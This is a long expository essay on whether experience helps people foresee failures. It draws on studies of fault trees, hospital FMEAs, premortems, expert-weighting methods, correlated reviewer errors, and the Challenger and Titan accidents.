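Suppose the hydrogen ferry has a small gas alarm with a sensor, a buzzer and a power supply. The alarm runs on the ship's electricity, with a battery as backup.

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, here a hydrogen leak with a silent alarm, and asks what could directly cause it. The sensor could miss the gas, the buzzer could be broken, or the alarm could have no power. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst connects them to the top with an "or". The alarm loses power only if the ship's supply is off and the battery is flat, so the analyst connects those two with an "and". Andrews and Lunt write in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that a finished tree gives the smallest combinations of component failures that would make the system fail, and the probability of system failure. For the alarm, the combinations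 are a bad sensor, a broken buzzer, or a dead supply together with a flat battery.

Suppose that during a leak the sensor has a 1% chance of missing the gas, the buzzer a 0.5% chance of being broken, the ship's supply a 2% chance of being off and the battery a 5% chance of being flat. If these failures are independent, the alarm has no power in 0.1% of leaks (0.02 × 0.05) and stays silent in about 1.6% of them.

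That figure can be badly wrong if the tree leaves out a cause of failure. If crews sometimes unplug the alarm because it keeps going off for no reason, and there is a 5% chance that they have done so when a leak occurs, the alarm stays silent in about 6.5% of leaks. That is four times the calculated figure, and nothing in the calculation would show that a branch was missing.

The multiplication would also be wrong if seawater could knock out the ship's supply and the battery together. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the real example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Nobody had kept the systems' control cables apart, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

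An FMEA works in the opposite direction, from the parts to the consequences. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual hospital procedure. A team from several professions maps a process, lists what could fail at each step, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability. A high detectability score means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, which it uses to decide what to fix first. Three rows for the alarm might look like this:

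| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Salt blocks it | Alarm misses a leak | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Battery | Goes flat | No alarm if the ship's supply fails | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 |
| Buzzer | Sounds without a leak | Crew stops trusting it | 5 | 7 | 2 | 70 |

An analyst can't learn from either method that salt blocks sensors or that crews unplug annoying alarms, but one who has worked at sea may know both. Experience also affects how analysts score the failures and when they decide the list is long enough.

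Judging whether a fault tree is complete may be especially hard with a new technology. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review of psychological research for engineers, suggests that experts do this by remembering trees for similar problems and what those trees typically left out, which nobody can do for a truly novel system. Ericson (1999) sensibly advises engineers to start a fault tree early in a project, before changes become too costly, but this means they do much of the work before anyone has operated the system.

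### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice that a fault tree is incomplete. Their tree showed reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, each with more specific causes under it, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays fell under each branch.

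Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If the second group had realised what was missing, they would have added its share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Share of failures | Students, full tree | Students, shortened tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, shortened tree |
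|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 10.8% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 24.8% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 2.5% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | | 44.1% |
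| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 13 | 16 |

The students with the shortened tree should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Another 26 students saw a tree with the other three branches removed instead, and they put 23% under "all other problems" when they should have put 61%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest a larger difference. Students who saw the full tree gave the three branches 39 percentage points. When those branches were removed, only about 6 of the points, or 16%, moved to "all other problems". Mechanics gave the same branches 38 points, and more than 15, or 41%, moved. So the mechanics seem to have allowed for more of what was missing, though still less than half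 of it. There were only 29 mechanics, so some of the difference may be chance. The share that moved also depends on which branches are removed, since it was 28% for students who saw the tree with the opposite branches missing.

The experiment measured whether the groups' estimates were consistent, not whether they were accurate, because nobody recorded why cars actually failed to start. It also didn't ask anyone to list causes. Mechanics asked directly what was missing would surely have mentioned the ignition. They mistakenly spread their estimates over the causes they were shown without thinking enough about the rest, and a busy reviewer reading a colleague's draft could easily do the same.

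An incomplete tree may also make a system look safer. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of the chance of any kind of starting failure than people who saw the full tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for these results. The first is *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could go under the battery or the starting system, so someone who can't see a starting-system branch may reasonably count it under the battery. The third is that people may find the tree credible and assume it includes everything important.

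Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, that ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designers couldn't eliminate it, and that credibility explained none of the effect. These findings moderately support the value of experience. If people underestimate missing causes because few come to mind, someone who can recall more causes should do better, as the mechanics apparently did. The findings also suggest that telling reviewers to distrust a list would help little unless they tried to think of causes themselves.

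One small branch of the tree shows how experience can go out of date. It covered seat belts and applied only to cars from 1974, whose designers had added a safety measure: the car might not start if the driver had not fastened the belt, or had fastened it before sitting down. A mechanic with 15 years' experience in 1970 would have had no reason to think of seat belts when a car failed to start.

### Hospital lists against incident records

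Hospitals allow a more realistic test because researchers can compare an FMEA with the incidents that staff report. In 2009, Shebl's team recruited two groups at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each group did its own FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose levels in patients' blood have to be monitored.

The two groups described the process in much the same way, with five main steps. Each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The groups also scored failures so differently that they would have prioritized different ones.

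The small overlap suggests that both lists were far from complete. Ecologists use similar evidence to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing some fish and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The second group found 17 of the first group's 50 failures, or 34%. If the 50 failures it listed were also 34% of all the failures there were to find, the total would be about 147. Together the groups listed 83 different failures, or 56% of that total.

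This estimate is rough. It assumes that every failure was equally easy to find, but both groups probably listed the obvious ones, which would make the true total higher. They may also have described some failures at different levels of detail, which would make the total lower. The second group still added 33 failures to the first group's 50, probably more than the first group would have gained by replacing one member with someone more experienced.

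Shebl and colleagues also checked the lists against the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the groups had listed. Neither group had listed the failures in the other nine. Seven of these were doses that staff had omitted, which was the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

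*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports a similar comparison at a British cancer centre. Two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers analysed the centre's radiotherapy for lung cancer and agreed on 36 failure modes. The centre gave this treatment to 750 patients over two years. Staff reported 38 incidents in that time, and the list covered 25 of them.

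In *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data*, Yang and colleagues in Seattle tested a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff plan stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. Gilmore and Rowbottom report that the FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents.

| Process | Reported incidents | Of a type on the list | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics (Shebl and colleagues) | 22 | 13 | 59% |
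| Lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Stereotactic radiotherapy (Yang and colleagues) | 33 | 20 | 61% |

The hit rates are surprisingly similar, but they probably overstate how well the method would foresee failures in a new technology, because reviewers would have no past incidents with it to remember. The antibiotic incidents had happened before the groups met, in hospitals where the members worked, and the lung radiotherapy service was already well established.

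Most of what the teams missed was minor. The incidents missing from the two radiotherapy lists had low average severity scores, and none of the 38 at the British centre harmed a patient. A team may be right to leave out problems like a late appointment so that it can spend its time on failures that could kill someone.

False alarms are harder to count. The lung radiotherapy team had foreseen 25 of the incidents, and five failure modes accounted for 18 of those. The other seven incidents can have involved at most seven more failure modes, so at least 24 of the 36 on the team's list produced no reported incident in two years. Those count as false alarms under the scoring used for Ruth and Owen, but staff may have prevented some failures because they knew about them. The list also included treating the wrong patient, which any clinic should worry about even if it never happens.

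### Things that nobody does

Of the 22 incidents that the two British lists missed, 16 involved staff doing something late or not at all. Staff omitted seven antibiotic doses, delayed radiotherapy six times, twice failed to take a required image, and once didn't tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed.

Gilmore and Rowbottom say that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions. They suspect that scoring also steered people towards physical harm, because the consequences of a delay are often hard to quantify. Nielsen's usability evaluators had similar trouble noticing what was missing from paper designs. Strigini also warns that omissions are hard to find, but expects experts to be fairly good at finding errors in front of them, because people are good at using cues.

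Long experience may not help people much in listing the ways a system will fail, and might even make them worse at it. Late or missed doses could be so routine on a busy ward that nurses and doctors stop thinking of them as failures. The study didn't compare experienced staff with newcomers, so it can't confirm this.

It might help more to ask what makes sure each step of a process happens at all, which Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest a team do once it has mapped the process. For the ferry's alarm, the team would ask who makes sure someone tests the battery. A person with no experience of ships could ask that.

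The way the cancer centre drew up its list may also have mattered. Gilmore, a physicist, drafted 34 failure modes and sent them to the rest of the team, who removed two and added four. This saved time, and the whole exercise took only about 30 staff hours. But much like the mechanics with the shortened tree, the team had a plausible list in front of them that left out delays. Asking people to write their own lists before they see a draft would take little extra time.

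Teams can also add to a list as incidents occur. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes* describes a department where a safety officer checked staff reports for new failures to add to the existing FMEA. The officer considered only failures that could expose someone to radiation unintentionally, so most delays would presumably have stayed off the list. For a new technology, such updates help only after the first failures have happened.

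### Scoring the failures

People who agree on a list can still disagree widely about which items matter. Before the lung radiotherapy team met, its members separately scored the 34 draft failure modes. For half of the failure modes, their scores for severity, probability or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. Some members had pictured a serious but unlikely version of a failure, and others a mild and common one. The team settled these differences in a two-hour meeting.

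Multiplying the scores creates further problems. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has a product of 192, and so does one with scores of 8, 3 and 8, although the second is far more serious. Raising the severity by one point takes the first failure to 256 but the second only to 216. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

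The team at the cancer centre gave the highest risk priority number to coaching patients' breathing during treatment when they didn't need it. Calling the wrong patient for treatment came 31st out of 36, because the team thought it unlikely and easy to catch. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to rank failures by severity first, which moves this mistake close to the top.

The five failure modes behind most of the foreseen incidents all ranked ninth or lower by risk priority number. This suggests poor prediction, though the mismatch may be partly because staff can't report failures they don't notice. The team had given its three top-ranked failures the worst possible score for detectability.

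The antibiotic groups also expected failures to be more frequent and more harmful than incident reports indicated. They thought most would happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents generally expected a repeat about once a year. Staff don't report every incident, so the groups' frequency estimates may have been more accurate.

Slovic and colleagues report that Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known specialists in soil and foundations to predict how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The errors probably weren't independent, since the engineers were judging the same embankment and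 may have used similar methods. But the possibility of shared errors is also a reason for caution when several veterans agree. These engineers already knew which failure to consider, and their reputation still didn't ensure that they could judge the height at which it would happen.

### What these tests can say about experience

None of these studies compared people with five years' experience to people with 25. The fault-tree study gave the mechanics' average experience but didn't report whether the longest-serving ones did better. The hospital studies described their teams by profession, and the embankment engineers qualified by reputation. So the evidence shows that experienced people miss a lot, but it doesn't show whether less experienced people would miss more.

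The results from the mechanics and from Nielsen's specialists in telephone systems suggest that they would. Strigini, much like Klein and Dane, thinks experts do well by recognising familiar kinds of problem and go wrong when they apply a well-learned rule where it doesn't fit. He asks whether an expert on the safety of electromechanical equipment can still be trusted to judge equipment that runs on software, and leaves the question open.

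Strigini also argues that when a system has to be extremely reliable, an expert's pessimism deserves more trust than their optimism. An engineer who says that a new system won't be reliable enough may well have seen similar projects fail. But nobody can learn from watching a single system that it will fail less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The same reasoning applies to lists of failure modes, because colleagues can examine and perhaps test an item that a veteran adds, but they have little to check when a veteran says that nothing is missing. The hospital teams included people with direct knowledge of the work, yet about four in ten reported incidents were of a kind they hadn't listed.

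## Premortems and group methods: substitutes for experience or ways to use it

When the hospital teams listed what could go wrong with two antibiotics, they left out missed doses, although anyone who has worked on a ward knows this happens. People can have relevant experience and still not mention it when asked for a list. Premortems and structured elicitation change how an organisation asks people what could go wrong. If these methods work, the organisation could learn more from its veterans, or perhaps manage with fewer of them.

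### How a premortem works

Gary Klein, who studied the fire officers, also devised the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the team hears a briefing on the plan, and then the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are recorded. The project manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In a 2003 version, which appears in the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to one another.

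Klein gives two reasons why a premortem should work better than asking what might go wrong. People think of more reasons for an event if they assume it has already happened, and they can express doubts more safely when the leader has told everyone to explain a failure.

One team was preparing to give new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run when people needed quick results. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

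Even people who study decisions can find it hard to speak up. McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class on premortems taught by Klein, in which he gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody offered any, although McDermott had noticed something odd about the order of events.

In the laptop case, the premortem brought out what people already knew. A newcomer who had never seen the field laptops could have imagined the failure just as vividly and still missed the problem. So the example supports using premortems to draw on experience, but gives little reason to think they can replace it.

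### Longer lists

The best-known figure about premortems is misleading. Klein writes that 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. But according to *The premortem*, an online summary of the research, people gave about 30% more reasons when they treated the event as certain than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell's team didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the result doesn't show whether people identified more correct ones.

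Others have repeated the claim in slightly different words. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) omits "correctly" but keeps the 30%. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a recommendation from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

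A list can grow by 30% without becoming much more useful. Ruth's list of 60 warnings about the hydrogen ferry would grow to 78. She had already foreseen nine of the ten failures, so at least 17 of her 18 new warnings would be false alarms. Owen had foreseen only four of the ten, so a longer list could have helped him much more.

How many more reasons for failure people find with a premortem also depends on the method it is compared with. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and those who did a premortem gave about as many reasons for failure as those who imagined the worst case. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons.

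EFCOG has records from 39 premortems for projects at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The sessions took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session. The projects later reviewed their activities one by one to look for further risks. Of the 425 risks in the projects' final official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems.

The review came second and could add only risks the premortem had missed, so this doesn't show that the premortem was better. The registers also contain only risks that somebody thought of, so the 74% is not the share of actual failures that were foreseen. But the review added more than 100 risks, which is a good reason to do both.

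Thinking of a problem doesn't always lead a team to fix it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members, that held premortems early in a year-long game development project. On average, a team gave 17.8 different reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many teams worried that their game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels, but few simplified it. The researchers looked at how teams changed their plans after the premortem, but didn't test whether experienced developers foresaw more than beginners. Their counts also don't show how many of the predicted problems occurred.

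### Lower confidence

A premortem could also help by making people less sure of a plan. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

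Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a team gives its plan an 80% chance of success and lowers this to 60% after a premortem. The new estimate is more accurate if 60% of such plans succeed, but less accurate if 80% do. The students were judging a plan on paper, so there was no outcome to check their confidence against. The experiment also didn't compare them with people who had managed epidemics.

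Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who judged a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no detectable difference. That may not be true at work, because these students had no boss present. If premortems help by making it safe to voice doubts, they should help most where people are afraid of annoying their boss.

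People may also imagine the wrong kind of failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises four studies by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

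These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams reviewing a design might behave differently. Yet two of Klein's examples fit the pattern. One executive blamed a project's imagined failure on the chief executive's retirement, and another blamed a government agency's change of policy. Both warnings were useful, but a ferry builder also needs somebody to point out faults in the team's own design, such as a badly designed valve.

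Thinking about risks can make people more confident. *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (Jørgensen, 2010) reports four experiments with software professionals, who tend to underestimate how much work a project will take. In an earlier abstract, which the blog post *Interesting article on risk management in software development* (2009) reproduces, Jørgensen concluded that more risk analysis sometimes made them more over-optimistic and overconfident, although it was meant to make them more realistic.

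Perhaps people who have just written down ten risks feel they have the project under control, or struggle to think of an eleventh and decide that few remain. A premortem might avoid some of this by asking people to assume the project has failed, though the students' confidence also recovered once they had thought of solutions. Jørgensen studied optimism, not whether the listed risks came true. His results are a reason not to be reassured by a completed risk analysis, but they don't show that the list is useless.

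### Checking against real failures

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closer than the other researchers to testing premortems against real failures. They based their scenario on a historical case in which engineers added a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. After training in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming, each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and improve the plan.

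A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. According to *The premortem*, the premortem teams identified more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and more of the "black swans", the potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the historical case.

This is the best evidence that a premortem helps people foresee failures in a new design, but it comes from a single case, with 101 people in at most 25 teams. Some of the engineers may have recognised the torpedo's history. Part of the benefit may also have come from writing alone before talking, which is a normal step in a premortem but not in brainstorming.

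Because all the participants were experienced, the experiment can't show whether a premortem makes up for a lack of experience. To find out, researchers would need to compare beginners who did a premortem with veterans who didn't, and check both groups' lists against what went wrong.

There is also a little evidence that premortems improve performance. In another experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six time-limited field exercises. When they used a premortem instead of the usual military method of evaluating a plan, they committed fewer fouls and took no longer. But avoiding fouls in a short exercise is much easier than foreseeing how a ferry will fail over five years.

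### Collecting judgments separately

A list of failures doesn't show how likely each one is, but the idea behind the premortem can also help with estimates. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) recommends that experts make a judgment, imagine that it has proved wrong, and individually explain why before sharing their reasons. Other methods control when people hear one another's opinions.

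In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, usually without meeting. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons for the more extreme ones. The experts then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Because they don't know who gave which answer, seniority has less influence. A procedure like this might have helped on the Quebec Bridge, where Theodore Cooper's reputation let him dismiss other engineers' doubts.

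A weakness of Delphi is that when the experts' answers move closer together, it can be hard to tell whether they learned from one another's reasons or simply moved towards the average.

The *IDEA protocol* includes a discussion. Its name stands for four steps:

- **Investigate:** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth.
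- **Discuss:** The group looks at the answers, usually without names, compares reasons and clears up misunderstandings about the question.
- **Estimate:** Each expert privately answers again.
- **Aggregate:** The coordinator combines the second answers, usually by averaging, without asking the experts to agree.

Burgman's workshops followed nearly the same steps. In the one on frog biology, the highly rated participants did better than the others only after the discussion.

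Both procedures normally give every expert equal weight. *Cooke's method*, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their scores on a test. They answer questions from their field to which the analyst knows the answers, typically giving a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should. The analyst may ignore those who score badly.

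Suppose a veteran and a newcomer each answer ten test questions by giving ranges. The veteran's ranges contain four of the true values, and the newcomer's contain nine. Unless the newcomer's ranges are too wide to be useful, the newcomer will get almost all the weight, regardless of how many years the veteran has worked.

Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the questions used to set them. That test is too easy, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, but equal weights were somewhat better calibrated on the new questions.

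This moderately supports testing experts instead of trusting their reputations, although Cooke was evaluating his own method. Testing experts on a new technology is harder because the analyst needs questions with known answers. For the hydrogen ferry, most of these questions would have to come from older ships or from tests whose results the experts hadn't seen. A marine engineer might do very well on questions about diesel ferries and then get too much weight on questions about hydrogen.

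### When more reviewers help

Combining judgments helps much less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* reviewers estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is ρ. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the error in their average estimate:

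σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

If *m* reviewers made independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Number of reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

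If reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent reviewers. When ρ is 0.54, that limit is about 1.85, so two reviewers with unrelated errors are worth more than any number whose errors are correlated to that degree.

The 0.54 comes from a study of people who run *A/B tests*, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which works better. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience to look at 50 pairs of pages and pick the version that had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and 49.3% of the time when they felt highly confident. A majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

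Yet the practitioners agreed strongly with one another, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose each version about equally often, any two of them picked the same page about three-quarters of the time. With only two possible answers, two people who agree are either both right or both wrong, so the practitioners were making many of the same mistakes. Dooskin calculated that all 15 together provided about as much information as 1.8 independent judges, and thinks they shared folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

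If 15 people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right about 79% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it will be right only 60% of the time. But if each person does no better than chance, neither will the majority, even if their mistakes are independent.

Dooskin also describes an earlier survey in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight A/B tests. Nobody won the prize for getting six right, and the average was 2.3. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of the changes experts design improve the main measure they target.

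These results have several limits. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells an AI system for judging web pages, so it benefits if human experts look unreliable. Fifty tests are also too few to rule out a small amount of skill. Screenshots may not contain enough information to predict how visitors will behave, in which case experience wouldn't help. The study didn't test beginners or compare practitioners with different lengths of experience, and picking the better web page is a very different task from foreseeing how a safety measure will fail. But the study does show that a consensus can be misleading, since a manager who saw most of the 15 practitioners choose the same page would have had no good reason to feel more confident in it.

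Groups of AI models can have the same problem. Dooskin also asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge A/B tests, with 16 votes on each test. The models' agreement with each other was 0.74, but neither model's agreement with the real results was much above 0.2. Each panel of 16 votes was worth only about two or three independent judges, so a company that asks one model to review a plan 16 times may learn little more than if it had asked a few times.

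Including a less accurate reviewer can improve a group's estimate when the other reviewers tend to make the same errors. Suppose five veterans estimate how many months a new hydrogen sensor will last. Each has a typical error of 10 months, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so their average has a typical error of about 7.7 months. If an outsider with a typical error of 15 months replaces one of them, and the outsider's errors are unrelated to the veterans', the typical error of the average falls to 7 months. Replacing all five veterans with such outsiders would raise it to about 11.6 months if the outsiders' errors also had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, for example because they shared a background.

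EFCOG similarly recommends that premortems include a "wild card", someone with broad experience who isn't directly connected to the project, because such people tend to question what the team takes for granted.

The number of failures that reviewers list together depends on how much their individual lists overlap. Two people who each notice 40% of the possible failures will together notice 64% if what one notices is unrelated to what the other notices, but only 40% if similar careers have taught them to notice exactly the same failures. A marine engineer and a chemist who has worked with hydrogen will probably list more of the ferry's failures than two marine engineers, if each knows enough about ships or hydrogen to notice what could go wrong.

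## Accident investigations: unforeseen failures or unheeded warnings

Most studies of premortems and expert panels never establish whether the predicted failures happened. Accident investigators start with a failure that happened and can trace who foresaw it, how experienced those people were, and what happened to their warnings. Their reports contain some of the best evidence for listening to veterans, but little about how often veterans are wrong.

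### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, planned for the next morning. Their company built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. The forecast overnight low was 18°F, and the engineers wanted no launch below 53°F. One of them, Boisjoly, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he was very worried because a year earlier he had inspected the boosters from the coldest launch so far and found that a great deal of hot gas had blown past the seals.

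Roger Boisjoly had worked in aerospace for about 25 years and had warned of the danger in writing well before that night. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he asked for a full-time team to fix the joint and warned of "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities". He was right about which part would fail and how bad the result could be, though he seems to have pictured an explosion on the pad.

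NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, and the company's managers talked privately. According to Boisjoly's account, also at the Online Ethics Center, the general manager, Jerry Mason, told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four senior executives then voted to launch, without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

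The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems or that Thiokol's engineers still objected to the launch. The Commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

Industry experience doesn't separate the two sides. The executives also had long careers in rocketry, and Allan McDonald, one of the strongest opponents of the launch, was a manager. Boisjoly's advantage was that he had examined the damaged seals. This gave him direct experience with the part that failed, which a count of his years in the industry would not show.

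The engineers' evidence also looked weaker at the time than it does now. NASA called the temperature data inconclusive because, as McDonald told the Rogers Commission, the second-worst leak past a seal of this kind had come on one of the warmest launches. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged seals. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley showed that the pattern is much clearer when flights with undamaged seals are included. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones. Boisjoly had good reason to fear the cold, but no one on the call presented this comparison, which might have persuaded NASA.

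The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a less flattering account of the engineers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin and approved further flights. When worse damage appeared, they did the same. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argues that it did not require anyone to break a rule, and that Thiokol's engineers took part in it alongside NASA's managers. The night before the launch, these engineers asked NASA to reject a risk that they had helped to define as acceptable.

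The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about experience. The engineers learned where the joint was weak by working on it for years, but after years of safe landings with damaged seals, nearly everyone believed for a while that the weakness was tolerable.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked how likely people at NASA thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

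NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, or about one in every 68 flights. The first loss, Challenger, came on the 25th flight. If the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, that chance was 0.025%.

The engineers' estimates of the shuttle's risk were much closer than the managers'. This is a rare case in which two groups of experienced people estimated the same risk and later events showed which was nearer the truth. But Feynman collected some of the engineers' figures after the accident, when anyone would have thought the shuttle more dangerous than before. The managers had seen the same accident and still gave tiny numbers, which makes their error harder to excuse. Perhaps their figure was the level of safety NASA's plans required, and they had never treated it as a forecast.

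### The Titan submersible

The submersible Titan is the strongest recent case for trusting experience. It imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its owner, OceanGate, had built the hull from carbon fibre, although submersibles that go this deep normally have metal hulls. People who knew submersibles had been objecting for more than five years.

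The main source is the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), which describes these warnings among others:

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | What OceanGate did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot | 26 components needed attention, and the hull needed more testing | Fired him within days |
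| March 2018 | More than 20 submersible specialists | OceanGate should follow the industry's safety practices | Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, phoned to complain |
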